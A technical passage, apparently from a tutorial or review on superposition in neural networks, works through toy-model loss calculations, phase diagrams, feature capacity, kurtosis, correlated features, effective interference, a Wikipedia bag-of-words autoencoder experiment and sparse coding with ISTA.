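When $p$ is small, inputs with one active feature have a probability proportional to $p$. Leaving out feature $i$ therefore adds about $I_i\,p/3$ to the loss, where ⅓ is the mean square of a uniform value. Negative overlaps, as in the antipodal pair, add a loss only of order $p^2$. Making the features ten times rarer thus reduces the loss from leaving one out tenfold and the loss from storing it opposite another feature a hundredfold.

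### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of unequal importance with $m = 2$. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When they were sparse, it stored more than two, along overlapping directions. In a larger run, with 20 features in five dimensions, the less important features overlapped first, forming antipodal pairs. At lower densities, the more important features overlapped too, and other shapes appeared.

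The table compares three arrangements of five equally important features. It gives their losses at low density, keeping only the leading term from each source of loss.

| Arrangement | Features left out | Errors with one feature active | Errors with two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| two perpendicular directions | $p$ | 0 | 0 |
| two antipodal pairs | $p/3$ | 0 | $2p^2/3$ |
| regular pentagon | 0 | $0.08p$ | of order $p^2$ |

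The pentagon has some positive overlaps, so it causes errors even when only one feature is active. The figure of $0.08p$ assumes the best shared bias, about −0.29, and directions with a squared length of about 1.38 to compensate for that bias. Leaving out a feature adds four times as much to the loss as all these errors together, so the pentagon is the best of the three when $p$ is small enough.

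Results from trained networks are consistent with this. With equal importance and $p = 0.05$, Elhage and colleagues found that the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. The other directions moved away from a feature when it was made more frequent and closer to it when it was made rarer. At some density, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the rare feature's direction shrank to zero.

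### The phase diagrams

A *phase diagram* shows which arrangement results from each combination of conditions. The simplest one in *Toy Models of Superposition* covers two features in one dimension. Its axes are the importance of the second feature relative to the first, from 0.1 to 10, and the density of both features, from 1 down to 0.01. The colour at each point shows whether the network dropped the second feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the whole dimension. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks per point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

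*Toy Models of Superposition* also includes a theoretical version of the phase diagram, based on the calculated loss of three candidates: keeping only the first feature, keeping only the second, or storing both as an antipodal pair. The boundaries are sharp because the candidate with the lowest loss changes where two loss curves cross.

We can work out where they cross. Let the second feature have relative importance $r \le 1$. When both features are active, each output of the antipodal pair is too low by the smaller of the two values, which has a mean square of ⅙. The pair therefore costs $(1+r)p^2/6$. Dropping the second feature and always outputting its mean costs $r(p/3 - p^2/4)$. Sharing is cheaper when

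$$p < \frac{4r}{2 + 5r}.$$

The limit is 0.57 for equally important features and 0.16 when the second feature is a tenth as important as the first. If the second feature is more important, the formula holds with $1/r$ in place of $r$. Sharing therefore occupies a wedge of the diagram that widens as the features become sparser.

A second diagram covers three features in two dimensions. Its theoretical version includes dropping one feature, or placing two in an antipodal pair and giving the third its own dimension, but it leaves out the triangle, in which all three overlap. This omission is harmless for equally important features at low density, since the triangle has a loss of about $\tfrac38p^2$ and the pair only $\tfrac13p^2$. But if every active feature had the value 1, the triangle's loss would be $\tfrac32p^2$ and the pair's $2p^2$, so the triangle would be better. The best arrangement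 therefore depends on the distribution of the feature values as well as on their density and importance.

### Each feature's share of a dimension

To compare arrangements of different sizes, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature receives:

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i^\top w_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes $j = i$, so $C_i$ is 1 for a direction perpendicular to all the others and smaller for one that overlaps. For a feature with no direction, $C_i$ is 0 by convention. For directions of length 1, the common shapes give:

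| Shape | Dimensions | Overlaps with the other features | Share of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| antipodal pair | 1 | −1 | 1/(1 + 1) = ½ |
| triangle | 2 | −½, −½ | 1/(1 + ½) = ⅔ |
| tetrahedron | 3 | −⅓, −⅓, −⅓ | 1/(1 + ⅓) = ¾ |
| pentagon | 2 | 0.309 twice, −0.809 twice | 1/(1 + 1.5) = ⅖ |

In each shape the shares add up to the number of dimensions. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, who call the share *capacity*, proved that the total can never exceed $m$. A short proof uses the leverages $h_i$. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, $C_i$ is the squared correlation between feature $i$ and its tied reading. The leverage is the squared correlation for the best linear reading, which cannot be lower. Therefore $C_i \le h_i$, and since the leverages add up to $m$ when the directions span the space,

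$$\sum_i C_i \le \sum_i h_i = m.$$

The total can be less than $m$. Two directions at 60 degrees in a plane have shares of $1/(1 + \tfrac14) = 0.8$ each, which add up to 1.6, although both leverages are 1.

When Elhage and colleagues trained a network on 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at the values in the table, at 0 for dropped features, and at ⅜ for a square antiprism (eight directions in three dimensions). Antipodal pairs dominated over a wide range of densities. Some expected shapes split into smaller ones. For example, five points that repel one another on a sphere form a triangular bipyramid, which would give an average share of ⅗, but the features had shares of either ⅔ or ½. The bipyramid consists of a triangle (⅔) and an antipodal pair (½) in perpendicular subspaces, so features in one do not interfere with those in the other. Elhage and colleagues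 suspected that these shapes were at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains such splits with the eigenvectors of $WW^\top$, the directions that this matrix stretches without turning. If the shares add up to exactly $m$, every $C_i$ must equal $h_i$, which requires each $w_i$ to be an eigenvector of $WW^\top$. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features divide into groups that do not interfere with one another, and each group forms a tight frame in its own subspace. Scherlis and colleagues had already reached the same description by a different proof.

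To test whether training uses all the capacity, Ivanov and colleagues ran the toy model 3,200 times with 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and a range of densities. The shares added up to nearly $m$ throughout, with slightly larger shortfalls for very sparse features. At small widths this is weak evidence, because random unit directions in 16 dimensions already form almost a tight frame, with shares that add up to about 98.6% of $m$. In 512 dimensions the random total is only about 67% of $m$, so a total near $m$ there does reflect training.

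The shares do not determine the shape either, since four features each have a share of ½ whether they lie along lines at 45-degree intervals in a plane or form two antipodal pairs. Ivanov and colleagues therefore also examine the eigenvectors of each group's Gram matrix, which reflect the symmetry of the arrangement.

### Why high kurtosis favours sharing

Sharing a dimension pays when the first part of a dimension is worth more to a feature than the last. Scherlis and colleagues found an exact condition for this in a network that computes a weighted sum of squares instead of rebuilding its input. The target and the output are

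$$y = \sum_i v_i f_i^2, \qquad \hat y = \|Wf\|^2 + b,$$

where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

The condition involves a feature's *kurtosis* $K$, which is the average fourth power of its distance from its mean divided by the square of its variance. Kurtosis is high when most of the variance comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has $K = 3$.

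Sparse features have high kurtosis because they are usually 0 and occasionally far from it. Suppose a feature is active with probability $p$, and its active values have mean 0 and kurtosis $K_a$. The zeros multiply both the average square and the average fourth power by $p$, so

$$K = \frac{p\,K_a}{p^2} = \frac{K_a}{p}.$$

With the best bias, the expected squared error of the output is

$$(K-1)\sum_i \left(\|w_i\|^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i^\top w_j)^2.$$

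The first sum penalizes giving features the wrong weight, and the second penalizes interference. The factor $K-1$ is the variance of $f_i^2$, which grows as the feature becomes rarer. The product $f_i f_j$ of two independent features has variance 1 at any density. High kurtosis therefore increases the penalty for neglecting a feature but not the penalty for interference.

The interference cost depends on the directions only through their lengths and shares. Once each direction has its best length, increasing the share $C_i$ reduces the loss at the rate

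$$2\left(\frac{(K-1)\,v_i}{(K-3)\,C_i + 2}\right)^2.$$

If $K > 3$, this rate falls as the share grows, so the best allocation can divide a dimension among several features. If $K < 3$, the rate rises, so the best allocation gives some features a full dimension and drops the others. At $K = 3$, the rate is constant.

For $K > 3$, a feature gets a partial share if its importance lies in the range

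$$\frac{2\lambda}{K-1} < v_i < \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ takes the value that makes the shares add up to $m$. More important features get a whole dimension, and less important ones get nothing.

Suppose six features share three dimensions, five of them have importance 1, and active values are uniform between $-a$ and $a$, so that $K_a = 1.8$. At $p = 0.1$, the kurtosis is 18, and the sixth feature is dropped if its importance is below 0.18 and gets a whole dimension if it is above 2.1. At $p = 0.01$, the limits are 0.018 and 2.5. Greater sparsity mostly allows less important features to be represented, and hardly changes how important a feature must be to get its own dimension.

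The density corresponding to the threshold of 3 depends on how the active values are distributed. Under the same model, sharing occurs below $p = 0.6$ for these uniform values, below $p = \tfrac13$ for active values of ±1, and at any density below 1 for normally distributed active values.

The threshold also does not carry over to the ReLU network. A feature with values 0 and 1 has a kurtosis above 3 only when $p < 0.21$, but an antipodal pair of such features with a ReLU readout beats dropping one of them when $p < \tfrac13$. Scherlis and colleagues found that the two networks also arrange overlapping features differently, with the quadratic network spreading them over one large group and the ReLU network having a wide region in which shares stay close to ½.

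### How much sharing can reduce the loss

If there are enough features and each is rare enough, a cubic readout can recover on the order of $m^2$ times as much variance from overlapping directions as from perpendicular ones. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner attribute this gain to a balance between benefit and interference.

At low density and after rescaling, the loss falls, compared with dropping every feature, by an amount proportional to

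$$p\Big(2\sum_i \|w_i\|^6 - \sum_{i,j} (w_i^\top w_j)^6\Big).$$

An overlap of 0.3 contributes only 0.0007 to the second sum, compared with 0.09 if the readout were linear. The ceiling on the expression in brackets rises from $m$ to $m^3$ because cubing every entry of a matrix of rank $m$ produces a matrix of rank up to $m^3$. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove that a reduction of order $mp^{1/3}$ is still possible at higher densities. When $p$ is small, this is much more than the order $pm$ reduction possible without overlaps.

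These results describe the best possible dictionary. The proof uses the algebra of finite fields to build one with $m^3$ directions and overlaps of at most a constant times $1/\sqrt m$. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds such a structured solution.

### Training may not reach the optimum

Training can miss the best arrangement even in a tiny network. Elhage and colleagues found two-dimensional layers so hard to train that they had to fit each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss.

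The theoretical phase diagrams can also miss the optimum, because they compare only selected arrangements. Shi and colleagues cite a comment on the original paper in which Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension without a bias. When both features are dense and important, the best directions can point the same way, with $w_1 = w_2 = 1/\sqrt2$, so that each output is the average of the two feature values. For equally important features, the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$, which is lower than the $p/3$ from dropping one feature and, when $p > \tfrac47$, lower than the loss of the antipodal pair. The features overlap, but a decoder cannot recover both. With a bias, this arrangement no longer beats dropping a feature, because outputting the dropped feature's mean gives the same loss.

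Stopping training too early can produce overlap that looks like superposition. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the toy-model experiments and included a control with 20 equally important features in 20 dimensions, where every feature can have its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features appeared to share dimensions when each was active with probability $p = 0.05$, and about 82% did when $p = 0.01$. After 8,000 steps, none did, and the loss was close to zero. Training takes longer to separate features that are rarely active because they rarely affect the weights.

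The control is convincing because the correct answer is known, but Bal's percentages for overcomplete layers should be read with more care. Bal's printed formula for the share uses $\|w_i\|^2$ in the numerator instead of $\|w_i\|^4$, so it can give a value near 1 to a feature whose vector has almost zero length. This may be why Bal reports that all 40 dense features in 20 dimensions have their own dimension, which is impossible. Bal also describes a new regime of "diffuse sharing" for 160 features in 20 dimensions, with values of about 0.08 and squared lengths of about 1.40. Multiplying the two gives a standard share of about 0.11, close to the largest possible average of $20/160 = 0.125$, so the features use nearly all the available capacity, as in the runs of Ivanov and colleagues.

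Longer training does not always separate features that share a neuron. In experiments by Lecomte and others, random starting weights put several features on one neuron even though the layers had enough neurons for every feature. Shi and colleagues explain that noise, or a penalty that favours sparse activations, can then keep them there. Such sharing is called *incidental polysemanticity*. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron.

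A penalty on the sum of the absolute activations can keep two features overlapping even when a neuron is free. Suppose the features point in opposite directions along one neuron while a second neuron is free. Turning one feature by a small angle $\theta$ towards the free neuron changes the overlap from −1 to $-\cos\theta$, so the reconstruction error falls only in proportion to $\theta^2$. The penalty rises in proportion to $\theta$ because the feature now activates both neurons. Small turns therefore increase the total loss, even though turning the feature all the way to the free neuron would remove the interference at no extra penalty.

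## What changes when features are correlated?

Correlated features are active together more or less often than they would be by chance, which changes both how often cross-talk occurs and how large it is. If two features each have density $p$, they co-activate with probability $p^2$ when they are independent. When they are correlated, their co-activation probability $q$ can range from 0 to $p$ (for $p$ up to ½). At $p = 0.001$, features that always occur together co-activate on one input in a thousand instead of one in a million, and mutually exclusive features never do.

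The antipodal pair shows how much depends on $q$. With feature values of 0 and 1, its ReLU readings are wrong only when both features are present, so each reading has

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{q}{p(1-p)}.$$

At $p = 0.01$, this value is 0.99 for independent features. It falls to about 0.49 if half of each feature's occurrences coincide with the other's, and to −0.01 if they all do, which is slightly worse than always predicting the mean. The dictionary and the density are the same in all three cases.

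### Features that never occur together

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two problems for a readout. In *alternating interference*, only one of the features A and B is active, and the readout has to determine which. In *simultaneous interference*, both are active, and the readout has to report both without mistaking the combination for an unusually strong A.

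Suppose features A and B have an overlap of ½ and each has the value 1 when present. The tied reading of A is ½ when only B is present, 1 when only A is present and 1½ when both are. A ReLU with a bias of −½ and a doubled output turns these readings into 0, 1 and 2. This solves the alternating problem completely, but it reports A at twice its true strength when both features are present. A correct readout must rise between ½ and 1 and then stay flat, which a single ReLU cannot do.

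Suppose two features are each active with probability $p$ and both active with probability $q$. Alternating interference, where only one is active, occurs with probability $2(p-q)$, and simultaneous interference, where both are, occurs with probability $q$. For rare independent features, these probabilities are about $2p$ and exactly $p^2$. The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to $p$, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether features share dimensions. This assumes that a nonlinearity can keep the loss from alternating interference small. It removes that loss completely in the antipodal pair but only partly in the pentagon.

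Only one of a set of mutually exclusive features is present at a time, so interference from several features never adds up. If each has the value 1 when present, a plane can hold any number of them. For example, suppose 100 feature directions are spaced evenly around a circle. The feature that is present has a reading of 1, and its two neighbours have the next highest reading, $\cos 3.6° \approx 0.998$. A ReLU with a bias of $-\cos 3.6°$ removes every false reading, and multiplying its output by about 507 restores the correct value.

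The readout also multiplies noise by 507, so an error of 0.002 in the original reading is enough to produce a false detection at full strength. It also misses any feature with a value of 0.9, which is below the threshold. Gurnee and colleagues therefore argue that binary features suit superposition better than continuous ones. They point out that toy models rarely fitted more than five continuous features into two dimensions, while later experiments fitted many more binary ones. They also note that this comparison is confounded, because the binary features were mutually exclusive.

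Short phrases are an example of mutually exclusive features. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Only one two-token phrase can end at a given position, so the features for "social security" and "prime factors" are never active at the same position. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to 21 such phrases in Pythia, a family of open language models. They found neurons that responded to "social security" but mostly not to "social" or "security" in other word pairs. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases.

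Adding the activations of three of these neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. This works because the neurons have different false positives, so only "social security" activates all three strongly. The experiment shows that features can share neurons and still be distinguishable. The claim that the layer has more features than neurons is an inference from the enormous number of phrases and names that a language model can recognise.

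A code like the one on the circle needs large weights and large negative biases. With 100 features, the ReLU's input weights are 507 times their original size and its bias is about −506. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the early layers of the Pythia models, where they believe neurons combine tokens into phrases. This is indirect evidence that those layers use such codes, since large weights and biases can have other causes.

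### Cross-talk that adds up

Ten active features that each have value 1 and an overlap of size 0.1 with feature $i$ add 1.0 to its reading if the overlaps are all positive. If the signs are random, the typical size of the sum is only $0.1\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. When features are independent, a different set is active on each input, and the overlaps usually cancel in part. A correlated group has the same overlaps each time it is active, so if they add up on one input, they add up on every input where the group is active.

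In the random dictionary with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the typical overlap is 0.036. If overlaps of this size all have the same sign, 14 active features push an absent feature's reading above ½. With random signs, the standard deviation of the cross-talk reaches ½ only when 192 features are active.

Correlation can also make rare failures much more common. For an average feature in this dictionary, roughly two in a trillion groups of four other features produce a false reading above ½. If the features in one of these groups each have density 0.001, they are all active on one input in a trillion when they are independent, but on one input in a thousand when they always occur together. A guarantee for random supports therefore gives little assurance for correlated data.

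The general formula for the variance of the cross-talk on feature $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_{l \neq i} G_{ij}\,G_{il}\,\operatorname{Cov}(f_j, f_l).$$

For ten features with overlap 0.1, variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $r$ between every two of them, the variance of the cross-talk is $0.1\,\sigma^2(1 + 9r)$. Its standard deviation rises from $0.32\sigma$ at $r = 0$ to $\sigma$ at $r = 1$. If five of the overlaps are -0.1 instead, the sum at $r = 1$ is always zero. Correlation can therefore increase cross-talk or remove it, depending on whether the correlated features have overlaps of the same sign or of opposite signs.

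So far only the other features are correlated with one another. If they are also correlated with feature $i$, the average cross-talk depends on whether feature $i$ is present, and the difference is

$$\sum_{j \neq i} G_{ij}\Big(\mathbb{E}[f_j \mid i \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[f_j \mid i \text{ absent}]\Big).$$

When features are independent, every term is zero, so the cross-talk carries no information about feature $i$. But suppose a companion feature has the value 1 on 60% of the inputs with feature $i$ and on 5% of those without it. If its overlap with feature $i$ is 0.3, the companion adds 0.18 to the average reading when feature $i$ is present and 0.015 when feature $i$ is absent. This cross-talk makes the two cases easier to distinguish, while an overlap of −0.3 would make them harder to distinguish.

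### Effective interference

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine overlap and co-activation in one number. The *effective interference* of two features is

$$I_{ij} = (w_i^\top w_j)\,\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j] = G_{ij}\; q_{ij}\; M_{ij},$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the probability that both are active and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their values when they are. The definition applies to any activation written as a sum of features, including the sums that a sparse autoencoder produces. The three pairs below have made-up values.

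| Pair | Overlap | Co-activation probability | Mean product of values | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong overlap, never active together | 0.9 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| frequent, weak interaction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| rare, strong interaction | 0.2 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.001 |

The last two pairs have the same effective interference but cause different problems. If both features have equal activations whenever they are active together, those activations are about 0.22 for the frequent pair and 2.24 for the rare one. The frequent pair then has cross-talk of 0.045 on one input in ten, while the rare pair has cross-talk of 0.45 on one input in a thousand. Costa and Tolooshams therefore keep the three factors as well as their product.

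The first pair has zero effective interference, but whenever one feature is active, the tied reading of the other is 0.9 times the active feature's value. $I_{ij}$ leaves out this alternating interference because the product $f_i f_j$ is zero whenever either feature is absent. Effective interference measures how features combine within an activation, so it cannot replace the overlap for assessing how often a readout gives false positives for absent features.

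When $\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]$ is the same for all pairs, the effective interferences are proportional to the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix. For example, if the features are independent and each equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, then $I_{ij} = p^2 G_{ij}$. A purely geometric measure in effect assumes that $\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]$ is the same for all pairs. Unlike leverage, effective interference does not depend on the units of the features.

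If feature values are never negative, $I_{ij}$ has the same sign as the overlap whenever the pair co-activates. Costa and Tolooshams call a positive value constructive and a negative one destructive, because

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wf\|^2 = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[f_i^2] + \sum_{i \neq j} I_{ij}.$$

A positive value means only that the two contributions together have a larger average squared length than they would if their directions were perpendicular. It doesn't indicate whether the overlap improves a reconstruction. For example, two features with value 1 and overlap ½ add up to a vector of squared length 3. If the activation to be reconstructed equals this vector, the error is zero. If the activation is two thirds of this vector, the squared error is ⅓. The effective interference has the same positive value in both cases. Features can also interact strongly when the total is near zero, because large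 positive and negative terms can cancel, as they do in some sparse autoencoders.

Prieto and colleagues use "constructive" differently, to mean cross-talk that moves a feature's reading closer to its correct value. Whether cross-talk does this depends on the correct value, so the sign of $I_{ij}$ is not enough to determine it.

### Correlation in the toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested two extreme kinds of correlation in their toy model. In a correlated set, the features were randomly either all zero or all active, and each active feature's value was independent of the others. They compared these to the features for fur, ears and eyes in an image classifier, which tend to appear together. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature was active at a time.

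Two features in one dimension are enough to show how correlation changes the best arrangement. The table gives the leading term of the total squared error at low density, for feature values uniform between 0 and 1. Opposite directions have length 1. Identical directions have length $1/\sqrt2$, so each output is half the sum of the two values.

| How the features occur | Drop one feature | Opposite directions | Same direction |
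|---|---|---|---|
| never together | $p/3$ | 0 | $p/3$ |
| independently | $p/3$ | $p^2/3$ | $p/3$ |
| always together | $p/3$ | $p/3$ | $p/12$ |

Suppose two features are each active with probability $p$ and both active with probability $q$. Representing them with opposite directions gives an error of $q/3$, which is zero if they never co-activate but no better than dropping one feature if they always do. Identical directions give an error of $p/3 - q/4$, which is smaller than $q/3$ once $q$ exceeds $4p/7$, that is, once about 57% of each feature's occurrences coincide with the other's.

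Giving the two features the same direction preserves their sum but loses their difference. The sum is the first *principal component* of the pair, the direction in the space of feature values along which the data vary most. The remaining error of $p/12$ is the average squared size of the lost component, $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt2$.

The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained followed a similar order. When there was enough room, they gave correlated features perpendicular directions. With less room, they placed the directions close together, so the overlap was positive. With still less, they kept only the features' principal component. Anticorrelated features tended to overlap negatively, as the table suggests.

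One experiment placed six features in a plane, in three pairs whose members were always active together. When the features were very sparse, their directions formed a hexagon in which the members of each pair were neighbours. As the features became denser, the pairs gradually collapsed into their principal components. In the densest case, the result matched that of *principal component analysis* (PCA), which keeps the $m$ principal components with the most variance.

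When a network had three dimensions to represent two sets of three correlated features, training often produced three perpendicular antipodal pairs, each with one feature from each set. Features that occurred together were therefore perpendicular, and each shared a line only with a feature that occurred independently of it. In a larger network with two correlated sets, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular to one another, although the dictionary as a whole was overcomplete. Elhage and colleagues suggest that if trained language models have the same structure, researchers could treat features as almost free of interference on inputs that involve only one set, but they say this would need testing on real networks.

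### When cross-talk rebuilds the signal

Text has richer correlations than these sets because many words depend on a smaller number of topics. In such data, even a linear readout can recover more features than there are dimensions. The earlier limit on linear readouts, an average $R^2$ of $m/d$, does not apply here because it assumes uncorrelated features.

Suppose that the first feature is "mentions January", the second is "mentions July" and the third is "mentions one of these months", and that no text mentions both. Then $f_3 = f_1 + f_2$ on every input. The three features always lie in a plane, and we can read them from two dimensions with

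$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac23 & -\tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \\ -\tfrac13 & \tfrac23 & \tfrac13 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac23 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the 120-degree arrangement with the third direction reversed and every direction shortened to a squared length of ⅔. A text about January has feature values (1, 0, 1). The first reading is $\tfrac23 + \tfrac13 = 1$, the second is $-\tfrac13 + \tfrac13 = 0$ and the third is $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 = 1$. The cross-talk supplies a third of each present feature's reading and cancels out for the absent one, so no ReLU is needed.

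Prieto and colleagues show that this holds in general. Without a ReLU, the best tied autoencoder has a matrix $W^\top W$ that projects the feature values onto their top $m$ principal components. If the covariance matrix has rank at most $m$, the projection leaves every input unchanged (after subtracting the mean, where necessary). The reading of feature $i$, which is $\|w_i\|^2 f_i$ plus the cross-talk, must then equal $f_i$. Therefore

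$$\text{cross-talk on feature } i = (1 - \|w_i\|^2)\,f_i.$$

The cross-talk is proportional to the signal, so it is zero when the signal is zero. Real covariance matrices rarely have such low rank, but a few components often account for most of the variance. The error in the readings is then whatever lies outside the top $m$ components. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of these false readings, so the two mechanisms can work in the same network.

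This differs from the correlated pairs in the toy model, where the feature values varied independently within each pair. Every principal component therefore accounted for substantial variance, and dropping one made the two features indistinguishable.

One reason training favours the linear solution over filtering with a ReLU is *weight decay*, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights. For the projection, the squared lengths of the feature directions add up to $m$. To represent all $d$ features at full strength and filter out the cross-talk, the directions need a length of about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about $d$. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the total is 1,000 for the projection and about 10,000 for filtering. This comparison is rough, because a filtering network can drop features to reduce its total. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that they have no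 complete account of when each mechanism dominates.

The first experiment used autoencoders trained on 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a circle, like the months of a year. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network reproduced the circle, as PCA did. With six to ten dimensions, it instead arranged the features in antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions. With 12 dimensions, all the feature directions were perpendicular, so they no longer formed a circle.

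### An autoencoder for the words of Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as articles and prepositions. Each input was a *bag of words* that recorded which of these words occurred in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, ignoring order and repetition. They trained the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on about 1.6 million of these inputs and used 180,000 for validation. The features here are the words, so they have the correlations of real text but are known in advance, unlike the features inside a language model.

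With 200 dimensions, words from the same field, such as sports or science, had neighbouring directions. The clusters became weaker with 800 dimensions and returned when training included weight decay, in line with the argument about weight size. Words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 also formed meaningful clusters, because the network had captured their topic without capturing the words themselves, so a word's place in a cluster does not show that the network represents it well.

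In the data, January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and PCA of the twelve month features arranges them in a ring. PCA of the directions learned by a network with 1,000 dimensions produced the same ring. Words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lay in the direction of the months they usually occur with. When all twelve months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel, so a list of months does not produce a false reading of "Christmas".

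A linear decoder recovered the month features with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although no two of their directions were perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues count this as *linear superposition*, meaning that the features overlap but a linear readout is accurate enough. The lack of exact perpendicularity is weak evidence that correlations shaped the arrangement, since learned directions almost never meet at exactly 90 degrees. The match between the ring in the data and the ring in the weights is better evidence.

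As the number of dimensions grew, the months lost this arrangement and became nearly perpendicular to one another, while the rarer Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to word frequency, because frequent words gain more from having their own dimensions.

The clearest evidence that cross-talk can be useful is that some words are read more accurately in context than alone. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an $R^2$ near zero when each was the only active feature, but above 0.5 on the validation texts. In 81% of the samples containing "Beatles", the output for that word was closer to the correct value than when the word was alone. In similar texts without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading.

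Both mechanisms can act on one word, such as "Christmas". In the experiment, "Christmas" alone had an output of 0.2 instead of 1. A squared length of 0.6 and a bias of −0.4 would give this output, though these numbers and the ones that follow are illustrative. If "December" and other related words add 0.4, the output is 0.6 when "Christmas" appears with them and 0 when they appear without it. The bias prevents a false positive but also lowers the output for "Christmas" alone, and the related words restore part of that output.

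Prieto and colleagues tested how many words a linear decoder could recover from a network with 800 dimensions, counting a word as recovered if $R^2$ was at least 0.5. A linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words, and a nonlinear decoder recovered another 4,073. By this count, 89% of the words that the network represented needed a nonlinear decoder. The threshold is lenient, since a decoder can miss half the variance and still meet it. The count also doesn't separate filtering from useful cross-talk, because a word can need a ReLU and still benefit from its context, as "Christmas" does.

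Lengthening the text samples made the network's outputs easier to reproduce with a linear readout. Fewer principal components were also needed to explain 95% of the variance, as expected if low rank favours the linear solution. But longer samples contain more words, so the features were also denser, and density alone makes a ReLU less useful. The rings and clusters also appeared with another collection of web text, and in a small two-layer language model trained to list the words that had appeared so far.

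A ring can form even when inputs are uncorrelated. In networks trained to add numbers modulo 113, the numbers form circles even though no pair occurs together more often than any other. Prieto and colleagues explain that the calculation requires sines and cosines of angles, which form a circle when plotted. The points on the circle are then values of a few continuous features, so the circle would exist without any superposition. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to check whether the arrangement matches how often the features co-activate.

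### Inputs that break the usual correlations

Treating interference as noise works well when features are sparse and nearly independent, because the interference then carries little information about the feature being read. But when a few patterns explain most of the data, the best estimate of a feature depends on what usually accompanies it, so a network would have a lower average error if it treated interference as evidence.

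A feature that appears alone should be read more accurately if cross-talk is only noise, and less accurately if the network uses cross-talk as evidence. The reading got worse for "Beatles" and "Christmas", but these are selected examples, and Prieto and colleagues do not report the share of all 10,000 words for which context helps. The examples do establish that cross-talk can be useful, even in a network that also filters it.

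In the example with January and July, the linear readout has no error on the usual inputs, but it makes errors when the correlation fails. If the third feature appears without either month, the values are (0, 0, 1) and the readings are (⅓, ⅓, ⅔). If January appears without the third feature, the values are (1, 0, 0) and the readings are (⅔, −⅓, ⅓). In both cases, the readout weakens the feature that is present and gives nonzero readings for the absent ones. A ReLU would remove the reading of −⅓ but leave the false readings of ⅓.

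With a negative bias, the network may also fail to detect "Beatles" in a text on an unrelated subject. Testing such a feature alone would underestimate how well the network represents it on ordinary text, but a test using only ordinary text would not show how much the surrounding words contribute to the network's output for that feature.

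## How do sparse encoders separate overlapping features?

Suppose two feature directions have an overlap of 0.6 and only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The tied readings are 1 and 0.6, so both features pass a threshold of ½. But feature 1 accounts for the whole activation, so subtracting $w_1$ from $h$ leaves nothing, and the reading of feature 2 on the remainder is 0.

In this kind of reasoning, called *explaining away*, evidence for one cause makes another cause less likely. Vafaii and colleagues give the example of a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely. Similarly, a reading of 0.6 is good evidence for feature 2 if no other feature is active, but no evidence if feature 1 has the value 1. To estimate feature values from an activation, an encoder therefore has to compare readings with one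 another.

### Inference as a loop

*Sparse coding* compares the readings by choosing all the feature values together. For a known dictionary and features that are never negative, it looks for the values $\hat f_i \ge 0$ that minimize

$$\tfrac12\,\|h - W\hat f\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \hat f_i.$$

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction of the activation. The second, with $\lambda > 0$, penalizes the total size of the values and so favours explanations with few active features. A standard method for this problem, the *iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm* (ISTA), starts from $\hat f = 0$ and repeats the step

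$$\hat f \leftarrow \operatorname{ReLU}\!\left(\hat f + \eta\,(W^\top h - G\hat f - \lambda)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The Gram matrix appears because the tied readings of the current reconstruction are $W^\top W \hat f = G\hat f$. With $\eta = 1$, the step for a single feature is

$$\hat f_i \leftarrow \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(w_i^\top h - \sum_{j \neq i} G_{ij}\,\hat f_j - \lambda\Big).$$

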